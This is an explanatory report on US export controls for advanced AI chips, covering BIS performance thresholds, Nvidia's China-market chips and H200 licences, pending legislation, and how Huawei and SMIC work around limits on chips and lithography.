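An exporter must know whether a processor needs a licence before selling it, so BIS defines controlled chips with numbers that an engineer can work out from a datasheet. The definition is entry 3A090 of *The Commerce Control List* in eCFR, the government's online text of the rules. The thresholds are those of August 2026. BIS rewrote much of the surrounding regulation that November, but none of the changes listed in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) affects them.

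### How BIS measures a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. These steps make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The industry counts each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Datasheet speeds already include this doubling. The bit length is the length of the numbers being multiplied. Most AI chips work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same score at either length.

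Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits it runs at half the speed, so it gets the same score. When a chip's scores differ by bit length, the highest counts. Exporters leave out the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for matrices in which half the entries are zero. Including them would raise the H100's score to nearly 32,000.

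A limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid. A designer could split a strong processor into several small ones, each under the limit, and let the customer wire them together. BIS therefore also uses performance density:

performance density = TPP / applicable die area in mm²

Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area. These transistors have a channel that rises above the silicon surface, and foundries have generally used them since the 16/14-nanometre generation. The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4.

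| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of a data-centre chip |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | upper tier (3A090.a) |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | upper tier (3A090.a) |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | lower tier (3A090.b) |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | lower tier (3A090.b) |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | below 1.6 | outside both tiers |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | below 3.2 | outside both tiers |
| below 1,600 | any | outside both tiers |

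Exporters can ship some lower-tier chips under a licence exception. For upper-tier chips, the August text kept the AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for every country. The November rule removed that worldwide requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that licences are now required for exports to about 45 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate.

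The 4,800 figure comes from Nvidia's A100, the standard AI processor of 2020, which scores 4,992. Newer chips score far higher. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second and scores 54,000. Even gaming cards now reach 4,800, so BIS controls chips not designed or marketed for data centres only if they score at least 4,800, and it offers exceptions for those too. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scores about 5,300, and the version Nvidia made for China scores about 4,700.

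Huawei's latest processor, the Ascend 950DT, would need an export licence if it were American. The research group Epoch AI gives its speed as 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, from two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. That makes its TPP 8,000, about half the H100's, and its performance density about 10. Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, had a higher TPP, about 12,500 based on Epoch AI's production totals. It used two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many reportedly made by TSMC. Huawei now depends on SMIC, and probably chose smaller dies because a larger share of them work.

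### Chips designed to the line

Under the October 2022 test, a chip was controlled only if it had the processing power of an A100 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia could therefore avoid the controls with the A800 and H800 by slowing the links without reducing processing power. BIS responded a year later in the Federal Register with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced the test with the two tiers above and dropped link speed as a criterion.

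Nvidia announced three more chips for China within weeks. Based on their published speeds and die sizes, each falls just within a different part of the new limits.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Limits it stays under |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 2,400 TPP and 3.2 density |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | 3.2 density |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | 1,600 TPP |

The density limit forced Nvidia to use an H100-sized die for a chip with about 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance, because a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs at least 750 square millimetres of silicon to keep its density below 3.2. A designer would need more than 3,000 square millimetres to reach a TPP just below 4,800 without a licence.

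But neither measure covers memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. When a language model writes text for one user, the chip has to read all of the model's weights from memory for each new token (a word or part of a word). The greatest possible speed is therefore

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the weights

For a model with 70 gigabytes of weights, the H20's memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second allows about 57 tokens a second, while the H100's 3,350 allows about 48. The H20 is therefore faster at generating text for one user at a time, one of the most common uses of AI, even though it has a seventh of the H100's TPP. The H100's extra arithmetic capacity matters for training and for serving many users at once.

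BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, about 17 months after Nvidia announced it, without changing the general thresholds. When the US government approved sales that August in return for 15% of the revenue, Nvidia expected to sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates, But China Tensions Cloud Its A.I. Chip* (2025). Beijing then banned the chip, citing security risks, and Nvidia reportedly halted production. The Congressional Research Service found that China also effectively blacklisted another chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

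Chips designed to fall just under the control threshold exist because there are few suppliers. Nvidia sells enough in one country to pay for a chip designed only to comply with a regulation, and it can redesign a chip faster than BIS can write a rule. But having few suppliers also let BIS identify exactly which chip it had to deal with and who made it.

### Licences for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same arithmetic performance as the H100 but faster memory, so its TPP is also about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into a rule on 15 January 2026. The rule replaced presumed denial with case-by-case review for applications to export chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

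Having learned from the H20, BIS added memory to its criteria. It also set the performance limit to fit chips already on sale. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names along with the H200, scores about 20,900, less than 1% under the limit. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well over it.

The conditions make another China-only design difficult. A chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. BIS also caps each product's shipments to China and Macau at 50% of that product's shipments to American users, measured by total TPP since launch. A chip with no American sales would therefore have an allowance of zero. The H200 had been on the American market for more than a year, so its allowance is probably large.

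The exporter must also name Chinese companies that will rent the chips remotely, and show that the buyer screens its users. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment inside the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must enter the United States for testing before they go to China, which makes them subject to a 25% import tariff. Charging an import tariff may also avoid the legal problem with taking 15% of H20 sales. The Congressional Research Service had questioned whether the government could take that share, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a statute forbids BIS from charging for licences.

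Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Several large internet companies each got about 10,000 H200s. Beijing then restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

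Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the total covers all licensed chips of the H200's generation, Hopper, not only the H200. The total is far too small to pay for 600,000 H200s, so Nvidia must have booked most of those chips in other quarters or not yet booked them. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

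Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have the computing power of 880,000 H100s. The chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much. For now, a decision in Beijing rather than an American control is keeping them out of Chinese data centres.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Many members of Congress objected to the H200 policy. On 21 January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, a bill from its Republican chairman, Brian Mast. The bill would require a licence to export chips above one performance level and ban sales to countries of concern above a higher one, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). It would also let Congress block individual licences by joint resolution, much as it can block arms sales. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill because it would limit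 the president's freedom to negotiate.

The January version would also have revoked existing licences and stopped new ones until the administration submitted a strategy for AI exports (MS NOW, *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips*). By July the bill's supporters were trying to add it to the annual defence bill with two related measures, and Beijing called the three a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

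The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose consent it needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the final defence package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Act is meant to bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The H200 is one generation older, so the ban would probably not cover it.

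A ban in statute would make the controls less vulnerable to a sudden change of policy, because the president could not approve sales of Blackwell chips without Congress. But it would also make the controls slower to update. BIS took a year to respond to the A800, and Congress would probably take longer to amend a threshold that designers had found a way around.

### Selling chips just below the frontier

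Supporters of sales want Chinese developers to keep depending on American products, and argue that if Nvidia stays away, its orders will go to Huawei. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in August 2025 that China had about half of the world's AI researchers, and that selling to them would help make American technology the global standard. He estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion for Nvidia, growing 50% a year. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the January rule on similar grounds.

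Huawei's software is the best evidence for this view. Its CANN programming tools are years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Every developer forced onto Ascend finds faults that Huawei can then fix, but developers have little reason to use Ascend if they have enough Nvidia H200s.

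Opponents reply that the sales add computing power that China could not otherwise get. The H200 may be "just below the frontier" of Nvidia's range, but it has about twice the TPP of Huawei's best current chip. Mast argued that the chips would decide the future of warfare. Former officials have also said, publicly or to Congressional Research Service researchers, that trading security decisions for revenue or concessions breaks with past American practice.

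H200 sales add less to China's total supply of advanced chips if they replace sales of Huawei's Ascend. Most H200s sold this year would add to the total, because Huawei is short of chips rather than customers. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's output in 2026 depends on how much high-bandwidth memory it can get, and a company that can sell everything it makes loses few orders to a competitor. If Chinese memory production grows as planned, Huawei could have more chips than ready buyers by 2028, and American sales might then take business from it.

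Beijing's import restrictions suggest that Chinese officials take the threat to domestic chipmakers seriously. They also weaken Huang's argument, because a government that blocks chips its own companies want is unlikely to let those companies become dependent on them. Nvidia also does not need the money to stay ahead. Its revenue doubled in a year, and licensed Chinese sales made up about 2% of revenue in its latest quarter.

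The case against selling is stronger for now. Refusing a sale is also easier to reverse than approving one, because BIS can approve the sale later but cannot recall chips already in a Chinese data centre.

### Many weak chips for a few strong ones

A performance threshold does little good if the buyer can use a larger number of chips that fall below it. The target in this example is a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which has a combined TPP of about 317 million. The table shows what it would take to match that total with other processors. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, is a useful example of a chip made on an older node because TSMC made it at 12 nanometres on a die almost exactly the size of the H100's.

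| Chip | TPP | Chips needed | Logic silicon | Power of the chips alone | Network cables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 20,000 | 16 m² | 14 MW | 60,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 40,000 | 32 m² | see below | 119,000 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 134,000 | 109 m² | 53 MW | 535,000 |
| V100 | 2,000 | 158,000 | 129 m² | 47 MW | 633,000 |

The power column multiplies each chip's maximum rated power by the number of chips, and leaves out servers and cooling. The cable column assumes a network in which all chips can communicate at full speed at once, built from switches with 64 ports. With n levels of switches, such a network can connect up to 2 × 32ⁿ chips and needs n cables per chip. Three levels can connect 65,536 chips. The H20 and V100 clusters exceed that and need a fourth level, which raises the number of cables per chip to four.

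Silicon is a small obstacle. With about 60 large dies on a wafer, 158,000 V100s need about 2,600 wafers if every die works, or 5,200 if half do. One ordinary fab could process that many in a few months. The extra 33 megawatts would use about 290 million kilowatt-hours a year, costing $23 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The original cluster would cost $600 million at $30,000 a chip, before servers and buildings. A government that wanted a cluster of this size could easily pay for the extra electricity.

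The network is harder. In the simplest form of parallel training, each of N chips holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the data and then averages its corrections with all the others. If the corrections take up G bytes, the usual method has each chip send about

2 × G × (N − 1) / N

bytes at every step. This is close to 2G however many chips there are and however slow each one is, so eight times as many chips move about eight times as much data. Large models do not fit on one chip, and engineers have to split them up. That reduces this traffic but adds exchanges within every layer, and the chips sit idle while they wait for them.

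Faults also become more frequent as a cluster grows. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cables and switches, stops the run once in 50,000 hours. A run on 20,000 chips would then stop every two and a half hours, and one on 158,000 chips every 19 minutes. Engineers can work around this by keeping spare machines and saving copies frequently, but they still lose some time.

Earlier work treated electricity as the main penalty for using older nodes. *AI Chips* (2020), by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated the cost of making and running the same number of transistors at different nodes.

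| Node | Cost to produce | Electricity per year | Total over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $740 | $2,320 | $7,700 |
| 16/12 nm | $577 | $622 | $2,443 |
| 7 nm | $421 | $242 | $1,147 |
| 5 nm | $426 | $194 | $1,008 |

The three-year totals are calculated from the other two columns. In this model, a 7-nanometre chip costs only 14% more than a 5-nanometre one, while a 28-nanometre chip costs nearly eight times as much, mostly for power.

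Today's prices look different because the wafer is now a minor expense. Epoch AI puts a B300 at roughly $40,000. It contains two large dies, and a $20,000 wafer holds about 30 pairs, so the processed silicon in each B300 costs under $700. The rest of the price covers memory, packaging, testing, design and Nvidia's profit. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT costs about $20,000. At that price it provides 0.10 trillion 4-bit operations a second per dollar, against the B300's 0.34. A Chinese buyer therefore now pays more than three times as much for the same arithmetic at 7 nanometres, but the same for memory bandwidth.

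Substituting older chips fails at a larger scale. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Matching that with V100s would take 182 million chips and about 250,000 defect-free wafers a month, 50% more than the target capacity of TSMC's 3-nanometre lines. The chips alone would draw 55 gigawatts. Each V100 would also need its own high-bandwidth memory, which is already scarcer in China than logic.

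Older chips can therefore replace one cluster of 20,000 H100s, though slowly and expensively, but not a national industry's supply of new processors. Thresholds are better at limiting a country's total computing power than at preventing a determined state from training a particular model. BIS now also caps the total computing power that a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

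### Huawei's large clusters

Huawei is already trying to make up for weak chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, on sale since 2025, joins 384 Ascend processors across 16 racks so that they work almost as one machine. Nvidia's comparable product, the NVL72, joins 72 processors in one rack. With 910C chips, a CloudMatrix has the computing power of about 300 H100s, somewhat more than an NVL72 with B300s.

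SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix draws about 560 kilowatts. The version of Nvidia's NVL72 then on sale drew about 145 kilowatts and did a little over half as much 16-bit arithmetic, so Huawei's system used roughly 2.3 times as much power for each operation. This is a tolerable handicap where electricity is plentiful.

Huawei plans to release a much larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips in the last quarter of 2026, and one with 15,488 chips in late 2027. If the Atlas 950 uses the 950DT chip, it will match only about 4,100 H100s, or 17 of Nvidia's B300 racks.

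In an NVL72 or a CloudMatrix, every chip can communicate with every other at full speed. Huawei cannot build such a network for 8,192 chips, so it connects them in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. Each chip can send 1 terabyte a second into the network, slightly more than Nvidia's 0.9, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published the speeds between distant parts of the system, so it is unclear how serious this is.

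The design suits some kinds of work. Many recent models contain small sub-networks called "experts", only a few of which handle each token. Engineers can spread the experts over thousands of chips, and Huawei says that 96% of the resulting messages are only two bytes long, so the bandwidth of each link matters little. Training a large model is a harder test, and DeepSeek's failed attempt is the clearest public result so far.

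### Stacking older logic

Wei Shaojun, a chip scientist at Tsinghua University, proposed another way around the threshold in late 2025. He suggested bonding 14-nanometre logic directly to 18-nanometre memory, both of which Chinese firms can make without EUV machines. Thousands of tiny copper contacts would connect the layers, so data would travel a fraction of a millimetre instead of crossing the package. Wei expected such a chip to perform 120 trillion operations a second, at 2 trillion operations a second per watt.

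If those are 16-bit operations, eight such chips would roughly match an H100 and use less power. These were ambitious targets, however. The V100, made at 12 nanometres, performs about 0.4 trillion 16-bit operations per watt, so Wei's design would have to be nearly five times as efficient on a similar process. Shorter connections reduce the energy spent moving data, but not the energy the transistors use for arithmetic. Memory also works poorly when it sits on a hot processor.

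Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into each square millimetre of chip area than SMIC can print in one layer. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans stacked logic for 2028, on a TSMC process about twice as dense as the best that SMIC is likely to have by then.

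## How older machines can make advanced chips

SMIC has no EUV machines, yet it was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 and possibly a year earlier, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. It prints them with immersion DUV scanners, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to collect a wider cone of light. Chipmakers use the same kind of scanner for 28-nanometre chips, so a country that can buy machines for ordinary production also gets much of what it needs for advanced production.

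TSMC's original 7-nanometre process, in mass production by 2018, used no EUV lithography. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) identifies the scanner as ASML's NXT:1980i and says TSMC used it to make more than 100,000 wafers a month at very high yields. SMIC is therefore repeating a method that had already worked for TSMC, though with fewer machines and less practice.

### Printing lines closer than the light allows

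The tightest wires on a 28-nanometre chip have a pitch (the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires) of about 90 nanometres. An immersion scanner can print these in one exposure, since its single-exposure limit is a pitch of about 76 nanometres, but a 7-nanometre chip needs a pitch of 40 nanometres or less.

The simplest way to print finer lines on an older machine is to split the pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. The result depends on how accurately the scanner lines up the second exposure with the first. If lines and gaps should each be 20 nanometres wide but the second set of lines lands 4 nanometres too far to the right, half the gaps shrink to 16 nanometres and the other half grow to 24. Engineers call this misalignment overlay error. If it is large enough, neighbouring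 wires touch or a wire misses the contact it should meet.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids the second alignment. The fab prints a set of temporary lines and covers them with a thin, even film. It then etches the film off every flat surface, leaving it only on the side walls of the lines, and removes the lines. Each line leaves two thin walls, known as spacers, which serve as the mask for the real pattern. The thickness of the film sets the position of the final lines, and a fab can control that thickness precisely.

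Repeating the procedure on the spacers, which is called quadruple patterning, produces four lines for each original one and can in theory reduce the pitch to about 19 nanometres. The Belgian research centre imec used it in 2017 to make wires at a pitch of 32 nanometres, starting from lines printed on an NXT:1970i, an older scanner than the one TSMC used.

Spacers introduce their own errors. An executive at the equipment maker Lam Research told the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering that quadruple patterning creates three different widths that all have to match. If one film is slightly too thick, the error repeats across the whole wafer.

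The method also produces only long parallel stripes, while a circuit needs wires that stop and start. The fab has to interrupt the stripes with further exposures, using cut or block masks. At a 32-nanometre pitch, imec expected an immersion-only process to need three of these masks, so one layer of wiring would take four exposures. EUV could in principle print the same layer in one.

These masks reintroduce overlay error. The edge of each block should fall in the middle of a spacer 16 nanometres wide, so it can miss by at most 8 nanometres either way. When imec printed the blocks with a single EUV exposure, alignment errors and random variation used up about 6 of those 8 nanometres. A fab without EUV has to keep the errors of three separately aligned masks within the same margin.

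### What each extra pass costs

Around 2016, Semiconductor Engineering reported ASML's count of 34 lithography steps for a 7-nanometre chip made with immersion lithography alone and 9 with EUV alone. ASML had an interest in promoting EUV, and no foundry has used EUV for every layer, but nobody disputes that EUV reduces the number of steps.

SMIC's 7-nanometre process has just over 60 lithography layers, about 40 of them critical, according to Patel and colleagues. They assume, cautiously, that all 60 need a 1980-series scanner and that each scanner exposes 165 wafers an hour, half of what ASML advertises for its newest version. At that rate, one scanner running nonstop for a 30-day month makes about 119,000 exposures, enough for about 2,000 finished wafers. Fifteen scanners, the number they had heard SMIC was installing in its first 7-nanometre fab, could process about 30,000 wafers a month.

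At that output, each additional exposure per wafer takes up a quarter of a scanner's time. Adding ten exposures would cut the fab's capacity from 30,000 wafers to about 25,500 with the same machines. Each exposure also requires several etching and deposition steps, so the fab would need more equipment for those steps and more inspection between them, and each wafer would spend longer in the fab.

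Patel and colleagues estimated that making a 5-nanometre chip without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%. Lithography is only about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, so the total would rise by just under 20%. Fred Chen, a lithography specialist writing on the industry site SemiWiki, thinks even this is too high. By his figures, two DUV exposures are much cheaper than one EUV exposure and use half the energy. But his comparison covers only patterning and leaves out the chips that each method ruins.

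Those losses depend on the size of the die. In the simple yield model, the defects from each pass add up, so n extra passes that each cause d fatal defects per square centimetre multiply the yield by

e^(−A × n × d)

If d is 0.005 (an illustrative figure) and n is 25 (the difference between ASML's two counts), the extra passes reduce the yield of a 140-square-millimetre phone chip by about 16% and that of a 665-square-millimetre AI die by about 56%. EUV exposures also cause random defects, so the real difference between the two methods is smaller. Multi-patterning still lowers yield much more for AI processors than for phone chips.

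### SMIC's N+2 and N+3

SMIC does not publish details of its advanced processes, and most of what outsiders know comes from laboratories that buy Huawei phones and cut up the chips. SMIC's first 7-nanometre process, N+1, was used to make cryptocurrency-mining chips, which are easier to manufacture because they lack dense on-chip memory. The second, N+2, appeared in August 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, the processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. CSIS found that work on N+2 had begun by early 2020, before the October 2022 controls. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) established from measurements that SMIC's next process, N+3, is used to make the Kirin 9030 in the Mate 80 series.

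The most detailed public account is Ahmad and Wagner's (2026) teardown for SemiAnalysis, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* It compares the Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone chip made on N6, a refined version of TSMC's 7-nanometre process that uses some EUV. In the table, a standard cell is the basic block of a logic layout, and M0, M1 and M2 are the three lowest layers of wiring. Several of the N+2 and N6 values are calculated from percentage differences given in the teardown.

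| Dimension in nanometres | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a standard cell | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| M0 pitch | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| M1 pitch | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| M2 pitch | 42 | 40 | 40 |

The pitches show how SMIC worked around the limits of its scanners. M4 and the layers just above it have a pitch of 80 to 82 nanometres, about the least that one exposure can print. M1 and M2, with pitches of 38 and 40 nanometres, are at the limit of double patterning. M0 is beyond that limit and needs quadruple patterning. Its wires alternate between 21.5 and 24 nanometres wide. SMIC also uses quadruple patterning for the fins, the upright slivers of silicon that form the transistors. It appears to print lines 128 nanometres apart and turn them into fins 32 nanometres apart.

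Tighter pitches explain only part of the gain in density. SMIC also puts the electrical contact directly on top of each transistor's gate instead of beside it, which makes the cell shorter. TSMC does not do this on N6. N+3 reaches 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than N6's 107.7 million. These figures are for the densest standard cells, and a finished chip averages less.

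### Seven nanometres or five

Ahmad and Wagner call N+3 a third-generation 7-nanometre process, and *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) also puts it in the 7-nanometre class. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output to meet AI* describes it as an enhanced 7-nanometre node meant to perform like a 5-nanometre one. Both descriptions have some basis, because a node's name covers several measurements and N+3's measurements do not all belong to the same generation.

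"Late 7-nanometre" describes N+3 more accurately than "5-nanometre". Its overall density is about 5% higher than N6's and nearly 20% lower than that of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. TechInsights also found it much less scaled than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. N+3's lowest wiring layer, M0, does meet the 32-nanometre pitch that imec treated as a requirement of a foundry's 5-nanometre node in 2017, and is tighter than the 36 nanometres on Intel's Panther Lake. But M0 only connects transistors within a cell. M2, which carries signals between cells, has the same pitch as on N6.

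Patel and colleagues predicted in 2023 that SMIC could have a 5-nanometre chip in 2025 or 2026, with over 130 million transistors per square millimetre. SMIC's N+3 process arrived on time but fell at least 13% short of that density. TSMC has since moved further ahead. Nvidia's Rubin processors use TSMC's N3P process, which Epoch AI estimates at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, about twice the density of N+3.

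The gap in power consumption is larger than the gap in density. Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer arithmetic than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 watt to the Kirin core's 4.5. That is over five times as much work per watt, although Apple's better core design accounts for part of the difference.

### How many of SMIC's chips work

Nobody outside SMIC and its customers knows its yields. The published estimates mostly trace back to unnamed people, and they contradict one another.

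Two of the estimates date from 2023 and concern N+2. Patel and colleagues reported about 0.14 fatal defects per square centimetre, twice the density of TSMC's N5 and N6, based on what they called "a few soft remarks" from sources in China. They cited clean-looking transistors in teardown images and small performance differences between individual phones as supporting evidence. CSIS's industry sources put the yield at roughly 50%, compared with 76% for TSMC's early 7-nanometre production in 2017.

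These estimates differ more than they appear to. CSIS assumes 550 Huawei chips on a wafer, which implies a die of about 115 square millimetres. A 50% yield on a die that size means 0.6 defects per square centimetre. That is more than four times the figure from Patel and colleagues, which would give a yield of 85%. Part of the gap may arise because the defect figure leaves out chips that have no fatal defects but are too slow or use too much power.

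Yield estimates for SMIC's so-called 5-nanometre process rest on even weaker evidence. In May 2025, Xataka's *El mayor fabricante chino de chips está a punto de iniciar la* reported a yield below 30%, citing a Dr Kim, a former Samsung engineer who now does research for TSMC. Wccftech relayed a social media tipster's claim of 60% to 70% and another tipster's view that the first had made it up. Tom's Hardware reported that, after the N+3 teardown, a TechInsights analyst expected the tight metal pitch to cause serious yield problems but gave no number.

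SMIC's accounts reveal little about its 7-nanometre yields. TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) cited reports that poor yields were reducing the company's margins. Its gross margin then rose to 29.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. But SMIC attributed the rise to full fabs and a better product mix, and the figure covers the whole company, which mostly makes wafers for older chips.

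Low yields also matter less to SMIC than to a foundry that depends on commercial customers. According to Xataka, a process becomes profitable at a 70% yield. CSIS calculated that, at $10,000 a wafer, buying the entire output of a fab making 35,000 7-nanometre wafers a month would cost $4.2 billion a year, whether or not the chips worked. The Chinese state can afford that, but it cannot easily replace the scanner time spent on dies that fail.

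### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

The yield formula from earlier, Y = e^(−A × D), shows what this uncertainty means for AI chips. The number of whole dies that fit on a wafer of diameter d is roughly

πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

where the second term removes the incomplete dies at the edge. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, the size in Huawei's Ascend 910C, or 143 dies of 400 square millimetres, the size in its Ascend 950.

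| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 140 mm² phone die | Yield of a 665 mm² die | Good 665 mm² dies | Yield of a 400 mm² die | Good 400 mm² dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 91% | 63% | 50 | 76% | 108 |
| 0.14 | 82% | 39% | 32 | 57% | 82 |
| 0.3 | 66% | 14% | 11 | 30% | 43 |
| 0.6 | 43% | 2% | 1 or 2 | 9% | 13 |

The first row is TSMC's level according to Patel and colleagues, the second is their figure for SMIC, and the last is implied by CSIS's 50%. The 0.3 is an illustrative value between the two estimates for SMIC. It is close to the 0.26 implied by an Epoch AI example, in which an 800-square-millimetre die would yield only 12% if a Kirin phone chip yielded 70%.

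At 0.3 defects, the smaller die gives Huawei four times as many working dies per wafer. Each processor needs two dies, so one wafer supplies five or six 910Cs, with a total processing performance of about 69,000. The same wafer could instead supply 21 or 22 of the newer but weaker 950DTs, with a total of about 172,000, or 2.5 times as much computing power. At TSMC's defect density, the newer chips would provide about 1.4 times as much, so most of the benefit comes from SMIC's higher defect density. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) likewise treats smaller dies joined by advanced packaging as China's way to achieve reasonable yields and large volumes.

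The 950DT needs more of China's scarce high-bandwidth memory for each unit of computing power than the 910C did. Both designs also rely on packaging two dies together, and a failure at that stage wastes both dies.

The formula probably underestimates how many large dies are usable. Defects tend to cluster, so they spoil fewer dies than evenly scattered ones would, and Huawei can still sell some partly faulty dies. The formula is more reliable for comparing die sizes than for predicting SMIC's output.

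### Which fabs could convert

SMIC's 14-nanometre lines are the easiest to convert, because they already make transistors with fins and use some multi-patterning. CSIS's sources said that a fab can sometimes reuse more than 90% of its equipment when moving from 14 nanometres to nodes below 10. SMIC was producing 14-nanometre chips in 2019, and CSIS concluded that a lack of practice, not necessarily a lack of machines, kept it from making complex 7-nanometre chips in 2021.

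Fabs at 28 and 22 nanometres have immersion scanners, and Patel and colleagues say most of these fabs' etching, deposition, cleaning and measuring tools could plausibly serve at 7 nanometres too. Some owners planned from the start to move to more advanced nodes. CSIS cites a 2021 Chinese news report about a Shanghai fab that would open at 28 nanometres and later move to 14, with a capacity of 40,000 wafers a month.

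Most fabs for nodes older than about 45 nanometres have no immersion scanners, because they can print every layer without them. Fabs that process 200-millimetre wafers would have to replace nearly all their equipment to make advanced chips. Much of China's mature capacity therefore could not quickly be converted to making AI chips.

A 28-nanometre fab that converts to 7-nanometre production also loses most of its output. Suppose its present chips take ten immersion exposures each and a 7-nanometre chip takes 40. A fab with enough scanner time for 40,000 wafers a month could then make only 10,000. It could maintain its output by taking scanners from other fabs, as long as those scanners align accurately enough for the critical layers. Older immersion machines can handle some of the other layers.

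The fab would still lack several things:

- equipment for growing and shaping fins, since most 28-nanometre transistors are flat
- many more etching and deposition chambers for the spacers
- instruments that can measure errors of a nanometre or two
- a larger and more precise set of masks for every product
- a working recipe, with design rules and software that let customers lay out chips for it

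The recipe used to be the hardest part to get, but it is now spreading within China. Nikkei Asia reports that SMIC is copying its Shanghai method at its Beijing plants. Ahmad and Wagner write that the government has also directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong. Hua Hong may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. A licence shortens the learning, but each fab still has to find the faults in its own machines.

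### How far DUV can go

In practice, the limit on multiple patterning comes from accumulating cut masks, alignment errors and lost yield; optics alone do not set a firm one. imec has considered immersion-based octuple patterning, which repeats the spacer procedure a third time to make still tighter lines. Chen cites Chinese research that considered as many as six masks for a single layer.

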